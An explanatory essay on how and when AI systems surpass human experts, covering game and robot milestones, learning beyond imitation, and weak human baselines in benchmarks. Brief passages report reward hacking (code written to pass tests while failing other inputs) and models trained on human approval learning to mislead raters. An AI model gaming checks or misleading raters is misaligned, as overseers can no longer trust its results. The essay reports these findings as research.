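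Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports that Ace beat seven ranked professionals between February and April 2026, including Miyuu Kihara, the world number 26 in women's singles. These later results come from the company that built the robot, and Ace has not beaten any of the 25 women ranked above Kihara or any of the leading men. Unlike a person, Ace uses nine cameras to locate the ball and three further systems to measure its spin. Mayuka Taira, a professional who lost to it, said its lack of any visible reaction made it hard to tell which shots it disliked.

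At the Beijing half-marathon in April 2026, a humanoid robot made by the phone company Honor finished in 50 minutes 26 seconds, almost seven minutes faster than the human record of 57:20, which Jacob Kiplimo had set the month before. A remote-controlled Honor robot finished in 48:19, but under the rules the title went to the robot that found its own way, according to СЕГА's *Робот подобри световния рекорд в полумаратона*, a Bulgarian newspaper report. Teams could pick up a robot that fell, and the winner needed help after a collision near the finish, according to BGR's *A Humanoid Robot From China Beat The World's Half-Marathon Record*. A human runner who accepted such help would normally be disqualified.

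Xinhua's *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026) reported that a humanoid robot ran 100 metres in 9.39 seconds in August 2026, faster than Usain Bolt's 9.58. Three days later the Associated Press, in ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026), reported a new best of 8.86. Bolt did not race a robot, so these are only comparisons of times. The new ability is staying upright on two legs at that speed, which depends on motors and cooling as well as software. Speed alone would not count as a success for AI, since cars have been faster than runners for more than a century.

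### The cases side by side

In the table, "good amateurs" means strong players who don't earn their living from the activity. The chess and Go entries in that column are approximate. Chess 4.6, a program from Northwestern University, played at roughly the level of a good club player by 1977, and Go programs reached the strong amateur grades around 2010. Where developers tested a program only against top players, nobody knows when it passed the amateurs.

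| Task | Level with good amateurs | Beat the best people | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | 1962, on one win | 1994, after six draws and a withdrawal | Developers proved in 2007 that perfect play leads to a draw |
| Chess | About 1977 | 1997 by match, 2006 by rating | Programs gained hundreds of rating points |
| Go | About 2010 | 2016 (Lee), 2017 (Ke) | New version won 89 of 100 games against the 2017 one |
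| Limit hold 'em, two players | After 1997 | By 2015 | No opponent can expect to beat Cepheus over the long run |
| No-limit hold 'em | No clear date | 2017 with two players, 2019 with six | Professionals study with similar software |
| StarCraft II | By 2018 | Not shown | Grandmaster level in 2019, below the very best |
| Gran Turismo | No clear date | October 2021 | Sony added Sophy to the game as an opponent |
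| Drone racing | No clear date | 2022 in a laboratory, 2025 in competition | The human world champion won 5–4 in January 2026 |
| Table tennis | By April 2025 | Not yet | Beat the women's world number 26 in 2026 |
| Half-marathon | Between April 2025 and April 2026 | April 2026, by time, with help allowed | Robots beat the 100-metre record in August 2026 |

### How wide is the human range?

Researchers disagree about whether AI should cross the range of human ability quickly or slowly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, argues in *My Childhood Role Model*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, that the range is narrow. The village idiot and Einstein have the same brain parts, he writes, and a chimpanzee could not tell them apart. They seem to mark the two ends of intelligence only because human minds are the only ones we deal with in everyday life. On a scale of all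 possible minds, they would sit almost side by side, with a chimpanzee and a mouse some way below them and an enormous space above. If so, a machine that reaches the village idiot's level might soon reach Einstein's.

The essay compares brain designs and gives no number of years. Inferring a fast crossing from similar brains also requires assuming that a small difference in design takes little work to engineer. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, found that a fast crossing did not fit the record. Chess programs had spent about four decades beating steadily better players, and backgammon programs about two. Machine translation and automatic driving also seemed to be moving gradually through the range of human skill. The clear cases of a crossing in years were easy or narrow problems, such as arithmetic.

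Grace also gave reasons why general AI might move faster than chess programs did. Doubling a chess program's computing power added only 30 to 60 Elo points, while she roughly estimated that doubling the size of a human brain would add 300. The standard deviation of brain size is about 10%, so a doubling is about seven standard deviations on a logarithmic scale. Brain size correlates at about one third with intelligence, so a doubling is worth about two standard deviations of intelligence, which she converted to 300 points using a chess author's guess. She called the steps problematic, and I wouldn't put much weight on the figure.

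If the estimate were right, gaining the 2,000 points between a beginner's 800 and a champion's 2800 would take at least 33 doublings of computing power at the chess program's rate but only about seven at the brain's. If computing power doubled every two years, that would take at least 66 years at the program's rate and about 13 at the brain's. Chess programs took less than 66 years, so better software or bigger machines must have sped up their progress.

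AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* argues that the range is wide when measured by performance. In one competition for mathematics students, a third of the entrants scored zero while someone scored 100. In a 1957 study of laboratories, the best researchers were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. But a wide range of performance doesn't show that a better machine is hard to build. Harmful mutations arise in every generation, so people would vary in ability whether or not intelligence was hard to engineer, just as breaking a random part of a machine usually makes it worse however hard it was to design. The same reasoning weakens Yudkowsky's argument, since two machines with nearly identical designs can perform very differently if one has a broken part.

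One contributor to the online discussion *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?* cited older evidence that the range of human ability is narrow. The psychologist David Wechsler found in 1935 that, for abilities with a natural zero such as running speed, the best of a thousand people is often only two or three times as good as the worst. A machine can take decades to improve by a factor of three, or a single year. The winning robot in Beijing's half-marathon took 2 hours 40 minutes in 2025, a slow amateur's time, and the 2026 winner was more than three times faster.

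Both sides also assume that minds can be ranked on a single scale. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a 2026 philosophy paper, questions this assumption and notes that even forecasts of exponentially growing intelligence depend on it. The assumption is harmless in chess, where Elo ratings provide the scale. In general ability, a system may be far better than people in some respects and far worse in others, so its average could stay within the human range for years without the system resembling any person. Scott Alexander suggested this about self-driving cars in Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), though he found it surprising that the averages so often fell within the human range. A reader replied that people only stage contests between humans and computers when both have a chance.

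In 2025 Yudkowsky conceded that he had underestimated the distance between the village idiot and Einstein. He added that crossing it had still taken less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, or about five years. That is fast compared with chess, but slow compared with the days or months some people thought his argument implied.

### Where the clock starts, and how hard people tried

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of starting point. Alexander had once cited Go as a sudden crossing because, as late as September 2015, no program had beaten a professional in an even game, and six months later AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. He also gave 1997 as a starting point, when the best program, Handtalk, beat an 11-year-old only with an 11-stone head start. The crossing took about 20 years from then, about 30 from the beginner-level programs of the 1980s, and 48 from the first program.

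The fastest rise from beginner to champion on record is AlphaZero's. In 2017, this DeepMind program went from random moves to beating the chess program Stockfish after about four hours of training. *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?* argues that these hours should not count, because the first weak chess programs had appeared decades earlier. I think that is right if the question is how long a research field takes to get from poor programs to excellent ones. The four hours are still useful for showing how quickly a method that already works can master a new game.

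The time taken also depends on how much effort researchers put in. After Samuel's early success, many researchers treated draughts as finished, and for long periods few people worked on it. Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues began Chinook in 1989, so the project that finally succeeded took five of the 38 years. Go programs also improved gradually for decades, mostly through the work of small teams, before a company with far more money and computing power began working on the problem. Taking 30 years to go from beginner to champion in a neglected game is therefore poor evidence that AI would need 30 years in a well-funded field.

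For skilled professionals, the most relevant measure is how long AI took to go from the level of an ordinary professional to that of the best. This has taken less time than the full climb from beginner. A chess program first earned a master's rating in 1983, 14 years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov. AI Impacts found that IBM's Watson took two or three years to go from the level of the weaker champions on the television quiz *Jeopardy!* to beating the strongest in 2011. AlphaGo took five months from its first win over a professional to its win over Lee Sedol.

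## How can a system become better than the people it learned from?

AlphaGo began by learning to predict the moves of strong human players and went on to beat Lee Sedol. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also start with imitation, because developers first train them to predict the next word in a huge collection of human writing. It is hard to see how imitation could take a system past the people it copies. In chess, this kind of training would reward a system for predicting the move a person actually played, even when it was a blunder, so a better imitator should be a more faithful copy of ordinary play.

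*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this objection. Suppose three experts answer 60%, 70% and 80% of questions correctly, and a system learns to give each answer as often as the experts together give it. The system will be right 70% of the time, the average of the three, and an average can't exceed the highest number in it. The proof assumes that each expert is equally likely to have answered each question, that the system picks answers in the same proportions as the experts did, and that it has only their answers to learn from. Most methods of exceeding human performance work by dropping one of these assumptions.

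### Averaging out mistakes

The three doctors who each judged 80% of cases correctly were right about 90% of the time when they voted. With five experts of the same accuracy answering yes-or-no questions, again making independent mistakes, the majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

- All five are right with probability 0.8⁵ = 0.3277.
- Exactly four are right with probability 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 0.4096.
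- Exactly three are right with probability 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.2048.

The total is 0.942, so a system that learned only from these five people and always gave the majority's answer would beat every one of them. But voting strengthens whatever the group leans towards. If each person were right only 40% of the time, the majority would be right about 32% of the time.

A single model trained on many people's work can give the majority's answer without polling them. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word or move, and a setting called the temperature determines how it chooses among them. At temperature 1 it chooses in proportion to the probabilities, which is plain imitation. At temperature T the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If half of all weak players find the right move in some chess position and the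 rest split equally among five blunders, the model finds the right move 50% of the time at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 it squares the probabilities, so the right move gets 0.25 / (0.25 + 5 × 0.01), or 83%. At temperatures close to zero it plays the right move almost every time.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on about a billion games from the online chess server Lichess. They trained three models to predict the next character in the written record of a game, using only players rated up to 1000 for the first, 1300 for the second and 1500 for the third. Lichess ratings resemble Elo ratings, and an average player is around 1500. The models received no rules, board or player ratings. Each played 300 games against weak settings of Stockfish, and lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries. With the temperature near zero, the 1000 and 1300 models both played at around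 1500, better than anyone whose games they had learned from. In a blog post of the same name, Zhang and Malach (2024) report a similar result for Maia, an earlier program that learned from players rated 1100 to 1200 and plays at about 1500.

Lowering the temperature raised the 1000 model's estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. That fits the idea that it mainly removes occasional blunders. The 1500 model did not improve on its players. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because a 1000-rated player is like a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but the same isn't true of a 1500-rated player compared with a 2000-rated one. They found less variety in the stronger group's moves, but could measure it only in positions that came up more than 100 times, mostly openings and endings, so the explanation is plausible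 but not established.

The average online player is much weaker than a champion. If most players miss a deep sacrifice, it won't be the most popular move, and no temperature setting will make the model find it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that removing errors is not evidence that a model can devise solutions beyond those of a human expert.

Shared mistakes limit the gain even for good experts. Suppose that on half of the questions the five experts all repeat the same textbook, which is right 80% of the time, and on the other half they judge independently. Their majority is then right 87.1% of the time (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.942). If they always repeat the textbook, the majority is right 80% of the time, no better than a single expert. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a general formula: N votes with a correlation of ρ between each pair count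 as N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent votes. At a correlation of 0.5, five votes count as 1.7, and a thousand count as about two.

AI models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on 14,042 questions with four possible answers. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. The more accurate the models, the more their mistakes coincided, even when different companies had built them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of legal questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. The paper attributes this to shared mistakes, since models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A simple vote also counts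 the weakest model's answer as much as the strongest's, which probably lowered the score too.

But even very poor sources can be enough when their wrong answers differ. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2, a small, old language model, on statements that 100 simulated experts made about fictional people and places. Each expert had only 20% of the facts right, yet the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. For any given fact, about 20 experts agreed on the truth and the other 80 held many different false beliefs, so the truth was the most common answer even though most experts were wrong.

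The same researchers describe two more ways in which a model can beat each of its sources. One depends on some experts being more likely than others to answer a given question. Lawyers write more about law than cryptographers do, so a model that imitates whoever usually writes about a subject will tend to imitate someone who understands it. This fails on subjects where uninformed people write as much as informed ones.

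The other way is to combine facts that no single expert holds together. The information scientist Don Swanson did this by hand in 1986. He noticed that one group of medical papers linked fish oil to thinner blood, while another linked Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder of the circulation, to thicker blood. He suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial later supported the idea. A model that has read both groups of papers could make the same connection and so produce a new idea, but only a trial could show whether the treatment works.

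### Learning from results instead of examples

A system can also learn from what happens when it acts. Reinforcement learning is the general name for training by trial and reward, and The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* describes it as the technology behind both AlphaGo and the newer "reasoning" language models. The clearest example is AlphaZero, which taught itself shogi (Japanese chess) and Go as well as chess. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a loop with four steps:

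1. A neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move, together with an estimate v of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.
2. A tree search plays out many continuations from that position. It favours moves to which the network gives a high probability or value, and moves that it has seldom tried. It then produces its own probabilities, based on how often it visited each move. These are usually better than the network's, because they take account of what happens next.
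3. The program uses the search to choose moves for both sides until the game ends, and the rules of the game determine the result, z.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's and its estimate v comes closer to z. The adjusted network plays the next games.

Step 4 works by reducing a single number, called the loss:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

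The first term penalises bad estimates of the result. If the network rated a position +0.5 and the game was lost, the term is (−1 − 0.5)², or 2.25. After a draw it would be 0.25. In the second term, p is the network's probability for each move and π is the search's probability, and this term is smallest when the two agree. The last term keeps the network's internal numbers, θ, from growing too large.

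At the start, the network's numbers are random and so is its play. But some random games end in checkmate, and the network begins to learn which positions lead there. The search uses these better estimates to find better moves, which the network then learns to copy. The information comes from the rules of the game, so what the network can learn isn't limited to the level of the best human player. In matches of 100 games, AlphaZero beat Stockfish with 28 wins and 72 draws, and beat Elmo, a champion shogi program, with 90 wins, two draws and eight losses.

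In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues compared imitation and self-play directly using AlphaGo Zero, the program's Go-only predecessor. They trained two networks of the same design, one to predict human experts' moves and the other by self-play. The imitator was stronger at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours. But training on human games does not hold a program back if it can go on to learn from results. AlphaGo Master, which used human data as well as self-play, won all 60 of its online games against the strongest professionals.

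This method needs an exact simulation of the task and a result that a computer can determine, and most work has neither. The skill a network learns also does not transfer to other tasks. As *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, the AlphaZero method works for several games, but a network that has learned shogi cannot play Go well.

Developers have adapted the idea to language models by using problems whose answers a computer can check. They start with a model that has already learned from human writing and give it problems with known answers, for example in mathematics. The model attempts each one several times, and a program checks the final answers, so nobody has to write out a full solution. Training then makes the steps in successful attempts more likely and the steps in failed attempts less likely. Suppose that four of 16 attempts succeed, and that a success earns a reward of 1 and a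 failure 0. The average reward is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above average and each failure 0.25 below. Training therefore pushes three times as strongly towards each success as away from each failure.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published results for R1-Zero, a model it trained in roughly this way, using mathematics problems and tests that computer code had to pass. During training, its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 71%. The best students get full marks, so this was not superhuman. Later systems have gone well beyond school competitions.

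*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but with hundreds of attempts the base models solved as many problems or more. So the training may mostly teach a model to do reliably what it could already do occasionally. That is still valuable, and AlphaZero shows that learning from results can build skill from nothing. But a language model that never solves a certain kind of problem gets no reward to learn from. It may also learn to pass the checks without solving the problem, for example by writing code that passes the tests but fails on every other input.

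### More computation at the time of use

A system can improve without further training if it has more time to work on each case. In Go, the final AlphaGo Zero network had a rating of 3,055 when it played its most probable move without search, slightly below the AlphaGo version that had beaten the European champion in 2015. With five seconds of search per move, the same network reached 5,185, more than 1,400 points above the version that beat Lee Sedol.

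For language models, the simplest use of extra computation is to make many attempts and take the most common answer. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) reports that this raised one model's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, by 17.9 percentage points. The same method raised DeepSeek's R1-Zero from 71% to 86.7% on its mathematics exam. This works like combining the answers of the five experts, except that one model gives all the answers, and the gain disappears if every attempt goes wrong at the same point.

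A checker improves accuracy much more than a vote because it can pick out a correct answer that most attempts missed. For 98.4% of the questions in the Colombian law test, at least one of the 15 models was right, so a perfect checker would have scored 98.4%, compared with 84.3% for the vote. Similarly, a model with a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has an 88% chance of solving it at least once in 20 independent attempts.

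The checker has to be more reliable as the problems get harder. Suppose it accepts every correct answer but also 5% of wrong ones. If one attempt in ten is correct, about 69% of the answers it accepts are correct. If one attempt in a hundred is correct, the figure falls to about 17%, because there are more wrong answers for each correct one. A computer can check a chess move or a formal proof with an error rate of almost zero, but 5% would be very good for checking a business plan.

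### Speed, memory and copying

Machines also have advantages over people that don't depend on how they learn. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) lists several. Nerve cells fire at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor runs at about two billion cycles a second, ten million times faster. Nerve signals travel at up to about 120 metres a second, while computers can exchange signals at close to the speed of light. A computer can fill a warehouse, while a brain has to fit inside a skull. People can hold only four or five items in mind at once, far fewer than a computer can hold in memory. Software can also be edited, and a trained system can be copied at almost no cost, while each new surgeon takes as long to train as the first.

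These figures compare individual parts, but a brain has billions of cells working at once and does much more than a processor in the time of one processor cycle. AlphaGo Zero better shows how much speed helps in practice. It played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. A person who played ten games a day for 50 years would play 182,500, so the program played about 27 lifetimes' worth. Its speed made up for learning much less from each game than a person does. Lee Sedol became one of the best players in history after playing a tiny fraction of that number.

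Speed and copying make a system more productive but don't improve its judgement. A thousand copies of a mediocre lawyer would produce a lot of mediocre legal work, as with the cheap phishing messages in the 2018 report, and having them vote would not help much because they would tend to make the same mistakes. Speed and copying lead to better work when there is a way to tell good attempts from bad ones. Quantity is also sometimes part of the skill itself, as in an argument, where a chatbot can produce more words a minute than a person can.

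### Where the only signal is human judgement

Learning from results and choosing among many attempts both require judging a great many attempts, so it matters how much work each judgment takes. Computers scored AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games by applying the rules of Go, which took very little computation. If a person had needed one minute to judge each game, judging them all would have taken about 40 years of full-time work. A senior tax adviser might need an hour to judge an opinion, and an audit that really tests it might come years later or never. This is why AI tends to pass the best people first at tasks where a computer can determine the result. The 2018 report's sign about quick signals of progress reflects the same fact.

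When no such check exists, developers usually train on people's opinions. Raters compare pairs of answers and say which is better, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Much of what professionals produce can be tested only by people's opinions, so it matters to the professions whether a system trained this way can become better than its raters.

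David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, write in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that imitation can reproduce many human abilities "to a competent level" but probably can't reach superhuman intelligence on its own. Antonelli (2025), in *[Notes] Welcome to the Era of Experience*, quotes their objection to training on raters' opinions. If an expert judges an action before seeing its consequences, they argue, the system usually hits "an impenetrable ceiling" because it can't discover strategies that the expert undervalues. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee looked like a mistake to many professionals watching, but it turned out to be excellent. A program that learned from professionals' marks for each move would probably have learned not to play it.

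If a judge is right about 80% of yes-or-no questions and marks an answer correct when it matches his own, a system that is always right will score 80%. A system that copies the judge's opinions, mistakes included, will score 100%, so training for higher marks pushes towards copying. Kim and colleagues found this bias in language models used as judges, which overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. Human raters have a related weakness. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models on human approval and found that the models became better at convincing people, who had only a few minutes to check each answer, but no better at the tasks.

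There are also good reasons to think a system can surpass the people who judge its output. Judging is often easier than doing, and someone who could not find a proof or write a good novel may still recognise one. Many ratings are also more reliable than one. If each rater picks the better of two answers 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority of 25 raters picks it about 98% of the time. A system that learns from all of them can therefore outperform any one of them, although it will still learn their shared prejudices. Raters can also judge better when they have more time, or when another AI system points out mistakes they would have missed.

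To test whether a system can surpass its judges, researchers use tasks with known correct answers and hide those answers during training. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on answers from a much weaker model, roughly at the level of GPT-2. GPT-4 did clearly better than the weak model on language tasks, but only slightly better at predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. GPT-4 had already learned a great deal from human writing, so on the language tasks the weak answers perhaps only had to indicate what the task was. The result is encouraging for skills that a model already has in some form, but much less so for a discovery that would look wrong to all of its judges.

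The case for a ceiling seems stronger than the case against it, but the ceiling is probably the best that careful judges can recognise with time and help, which is higher than what a typical expert produces. Silver and Sutton's objection applies mainly when people guess at a result they haven't observed, like someone who judges a soup by its recipe without tasting it.

Many jobs contain both kinds of task. In a month-end account, a computer can check in seconds whether the ledger agrees with the bank statement. It takes months to find out whether the accountant set aside a reasonable amount for customers who will not pay, and even then the result depends partly on luck. An AI system could therefore become better than any accountant at the first task long before anyone could train or test it to the same standard on the second.

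## How can AI be compared fairly with the best people?

A chess program can be tested against the world champion, but most tasks have no champion. To set a human baseline for a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, researchers usually recruit some people and use their score. When a model beats that score, headlines announce that AI has passed humans, but the baseline rarely represents the best people. Most benchmarks don't have a human baseline. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of benchmarks for language models, found one in 146 of the 451 entries it checked.

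### Who the "human" score belongs to

By 2023, programs had outscored people on six of the ten language tests in SuperGLUE, a set released in 2019. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) traced where the human scores came from. The scores for ReCoRD, a reading test, came from 2,257 crowd workers, people who do small jobs online, who earned an average of $3.60 an hour. Crowd workers on six of the other tests earned $23.75 an hour. Declerck and colleagues suspect that the low pay explains part of the programs' large lead on ReCoRD.

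The people and the programs also answered different sets of questions. On BoolQ, a yes-or-no test, the programs answered the full set, while people answered 100 questions, about 3% of it. People scored 89.0%, and the best of the leading programs scored 92.4%. The standard error of a score of 89% on 100 questions is √(0.89 × 0.11 / 100), or about 3 points, so the gap could easily have disappeared with a different 100 questions.

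Some of the official answers were also wrong. For example, the answer given to whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel is yes, even though the passage describes shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo. A careful reader loses a mark here, while a program trained on thousands of similar questions may have picked up patterns that lead it to the expected answer.

A human baseline can also be higher than any one person's score. On many of the SuperGLUE tests, the human score came from the majority vote of several workers. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) describes a test of how well people and AI learn the rules of small simulated worlds. Its researchers recruited 517 people online, collected 20 attempts at each problem and used the 80th-percentile score on each problem as the "human" result, because low scores often seemed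 to reflect a lack of effort. This sensibly discounts people who weren't trying, but different people do well on different problems, so the composite could score higher than any of the 517.

The comparison also depends on which tools people can use. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI can build AI agents for business tasks, had two people attempt each task with a soft limit of four hours and let them use an AI programming assistant. The AI agent trailed the stronger person on most tasks. This is the right comparison for an employer whose staff already have such assistants, but it doesn't measure what people can do without AI help.

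Some researchers choose to compare AI with ordinary people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes testing a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, with the same instructions and tools as the AI. A system that reached "human level" by this standard could still be worse than every specialist.

Wei and colleagues argued at ICML 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, that existing human baselines are neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support firm comparisons between people and AI. They recommended a checklist for doing better. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a separate reporting standard for tests of AI's knowledge of dangerous chemistry and biology, shows what such a list can contain. It asks developers to state:

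- how many people took the test, what qualifications they had and how the developers recruited them;
- how the people scored, and how their test differed from the AI's;
- the conditions they worked under, including time, tools and incentives;
- if nobody took the test, why a human comparison would be inappropriate or infeasible.

These requirements would let readers see whom the AI had beaten, though they would not make a weak comparison group stronger. Declerck and colleagues found that benchmark developers often did not report even the number of people in the group or their backgrounds.

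### The best of a small group

Even careful studies usually include few professionals, however well they are paid. One comparison of AI with accountants had 12. If an AI system beats all 12, its estimated rank in the profession depends on how good the best of 12 accountants is likely to be.

Suppose researchers draw n people at random from a profession, then draw one more. Each of the n + 1 people is equally likely to be the best, so the last person drawn outperforms the best of the first n with probability 1/(n + 1). On average, then, the best of n people outperforms a fraction n/(n + 1) of the profession.

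The best of 12 people chosen at random from a profession stands, on average, at 12/13, or about the 92nd percentile. In a profession of a million people, about 77,000 would be better than that. If CheXNet had beaten all four radiologists it was compared with, it would have passed about the 80th percentile. The better of two people, as in *AppSci-Bench*, stands at about the 67th. A group needs 99 people for its best member to stand, on average, at the 99th percentile.

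Any particular group may be better or worse than this average. The best of 12 people drawn at random falls below the 80th percentile in about 7% of draws (0.8¹²) and belongs to the top 1% in about 11% (1 − 0.99¹²). Random drawing is also impractical for finding the very best, because researchers would need to draw about 6,900 people from a profession of a million to have an even chance of including one of its top 100. They have to invite people with outstanding records instead, which is easy in chess or competitive mathematics and much harder in tax law, where nobody publishes a ranking.

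Studies also rely on volunteers, who may be better or worse than average. The most sought-after surgeons may have no time to take part, while a study that recruits from one famous hospital may get an unusually strong group.

Luck pushes the other way, because the highest score in a group tends to overstate the skill of the person who got it. Suppose 12 equally skilled people take a 20-question test, each with an 80% chance of getting any question right. There is a 58% chance that at least one of them scores 19 or 20. An AI system that would get 85% of the questions right in the long run is better than all of them, yet it would often lose to the top scorer. A longer test reduces this problem, but the best of 12 people would still typically be at only about the 92nd percentile.

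### Human groups on a single scale

Researchers have also tried to place people and AI systems on a single scale by combining many benchmarks. The usual basis is a method called the Rosetta Stone, from researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress, and Google DeepMind. It gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and predicts the model's score from the difference:

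expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

This has the same shape as the Elo formula, with a benchmark in place of the opponent. The number a controls how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, one that is a unit higher 73%, and one that is two units higher 88%. A computer finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores, so the method can compare models that never took the same test. Epoch AI calls the work an early attempt at stitching benchmarks together.

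In March 2026, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* added people to this scale. Its researchers collected human scores from published studies, sorted them into groups and treated each group as another model. They then drew a straight line through the capabilities of the three leading models at each date and noted when the line reached each group's level.

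| Group | Capability | When the AI trend reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Average human: crowd workers and other non-specialists | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalist: advanced education in another field | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Domain expert: doctoral-level specialist or professional | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts: votes or team scores | 2.97 | No date given |
| Top performer: elite individuals or best recorded result | 4.53 | October 2027, projected |

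GPT-5 was the strongest model in the database, at 2.81, between the single expert and the committee. The projection for top performers has a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028.

On the trend line, AI took 29 months to cover the 1.99 units between the average human (a crowd worker) and the domain expert. The top performer is another 1.99 units above the expert, so that projection has AI reaching the top performer 29 months after May 2025, in October 2027. This holds only if the trend stays linear and the human scores are placed correctly on the scale.

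The top performer's position is especially doubtful because it comes from two scores. The top player on GeoBench, a geography benchmark, scored 90%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90% on the hardest part of MATH, a mathematics benchmark. At the trend's speed, an error of half a unit in this position would move the date by about seven months, which is more than the stated interval's five months on either side. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab acknowledges that the interval leaves out this uncertainty.

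Most of the groups have only two to four scores, and some of these rest on very little evidence. The skilled generalist's score on MATH comes from one doctoral student in computer science. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the expert score is an estimate by the benchmark's creators. GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, has two expert scores, 81.2% from one group of specialists and 69.7% from doctoral-level experts OpenAI recruited.

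That difference affects how large AI's lead appears to be. Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*, expresses the best model's score as a percentage of the human baseline, so 105% means 5% above the baseline. In 2025, the best model scored 93% on GPQA Diamond, which is 115% of the first group's score and 133% of the second's.

The mapping is already old. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra. One of the two hardest benchmarks in the mapping was FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. Teams totalling 40 outstanding mathematics undergraduates and specialists had collectively solved 35% of the problems in four and a half hours with internet access. In September 2026 Epoch AI declared the hardest tier of FrontierMath saturated. Using current models would probably change the slope of the trend line, but the human target would still rest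 on two people.

A reader of the mapping objected that AI clearly had not passed the average human, since average humans were still employable. The researchers replied that their claim covered accuracy on closed-ended technical questions, where the leading models had beaten real experts working under time limits. I think the reply is right, and it shows that a chart label like "domain expert" can mislead without the words "on these tests".

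### Tests that people find easy

The scores in the table also depend on leaving out eight of the 38 benchmarks, including ARC-AGI's visual puzzles and several tests of common sense. Designers had made many of these easy for people and hard for AI. When the researchers kept them in, the average human was rated more capable than the domain expert.

An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose a model with a capability of 2 scores 50% on a common-sense test and 80% on a science test. With a equal to 1, the formula gives the common-sense test a difficulty of 2 and the science test a difficulty of 0.6. An ordinary person takes only the common-sense test and scores 95%, while an expert takes only the science test and scores 80%. The formula then gives the ordinary person a capability of 4.9 and the expert 2.0, because the difficulty values depend mostly on the models' scores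 and the ordinary person did well on the test that was harder for the model.

Part of the problem is missing data, since experts rarely take common-sense tests. The researchers tried to fill the gap by assuming that generalists and experts would score 100% wherever average people scored over 90%. Most of the expert groups then moved back above the average human, but the estimate for the average human was still too high because the researchers had no scores for average people on hard tests, which could have lowered it.

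The deeper problem is that tasks have a different order of difficulty for people than for AI. Someone who can solve a doctoral-level chemistry problem can almost certainly say what happens to a glass of water when it tips over, but a model's success on the first problem is much weaker evidence that it will succeed on the second. One scale of difficulty cannot represent both orders. Removing the eight benchmarks makes the scale coherent but also removes the tests on which people had the biggest advantage. The crossing dates therefore apply to technical and scientific questions and do not show when AI matched people in general.

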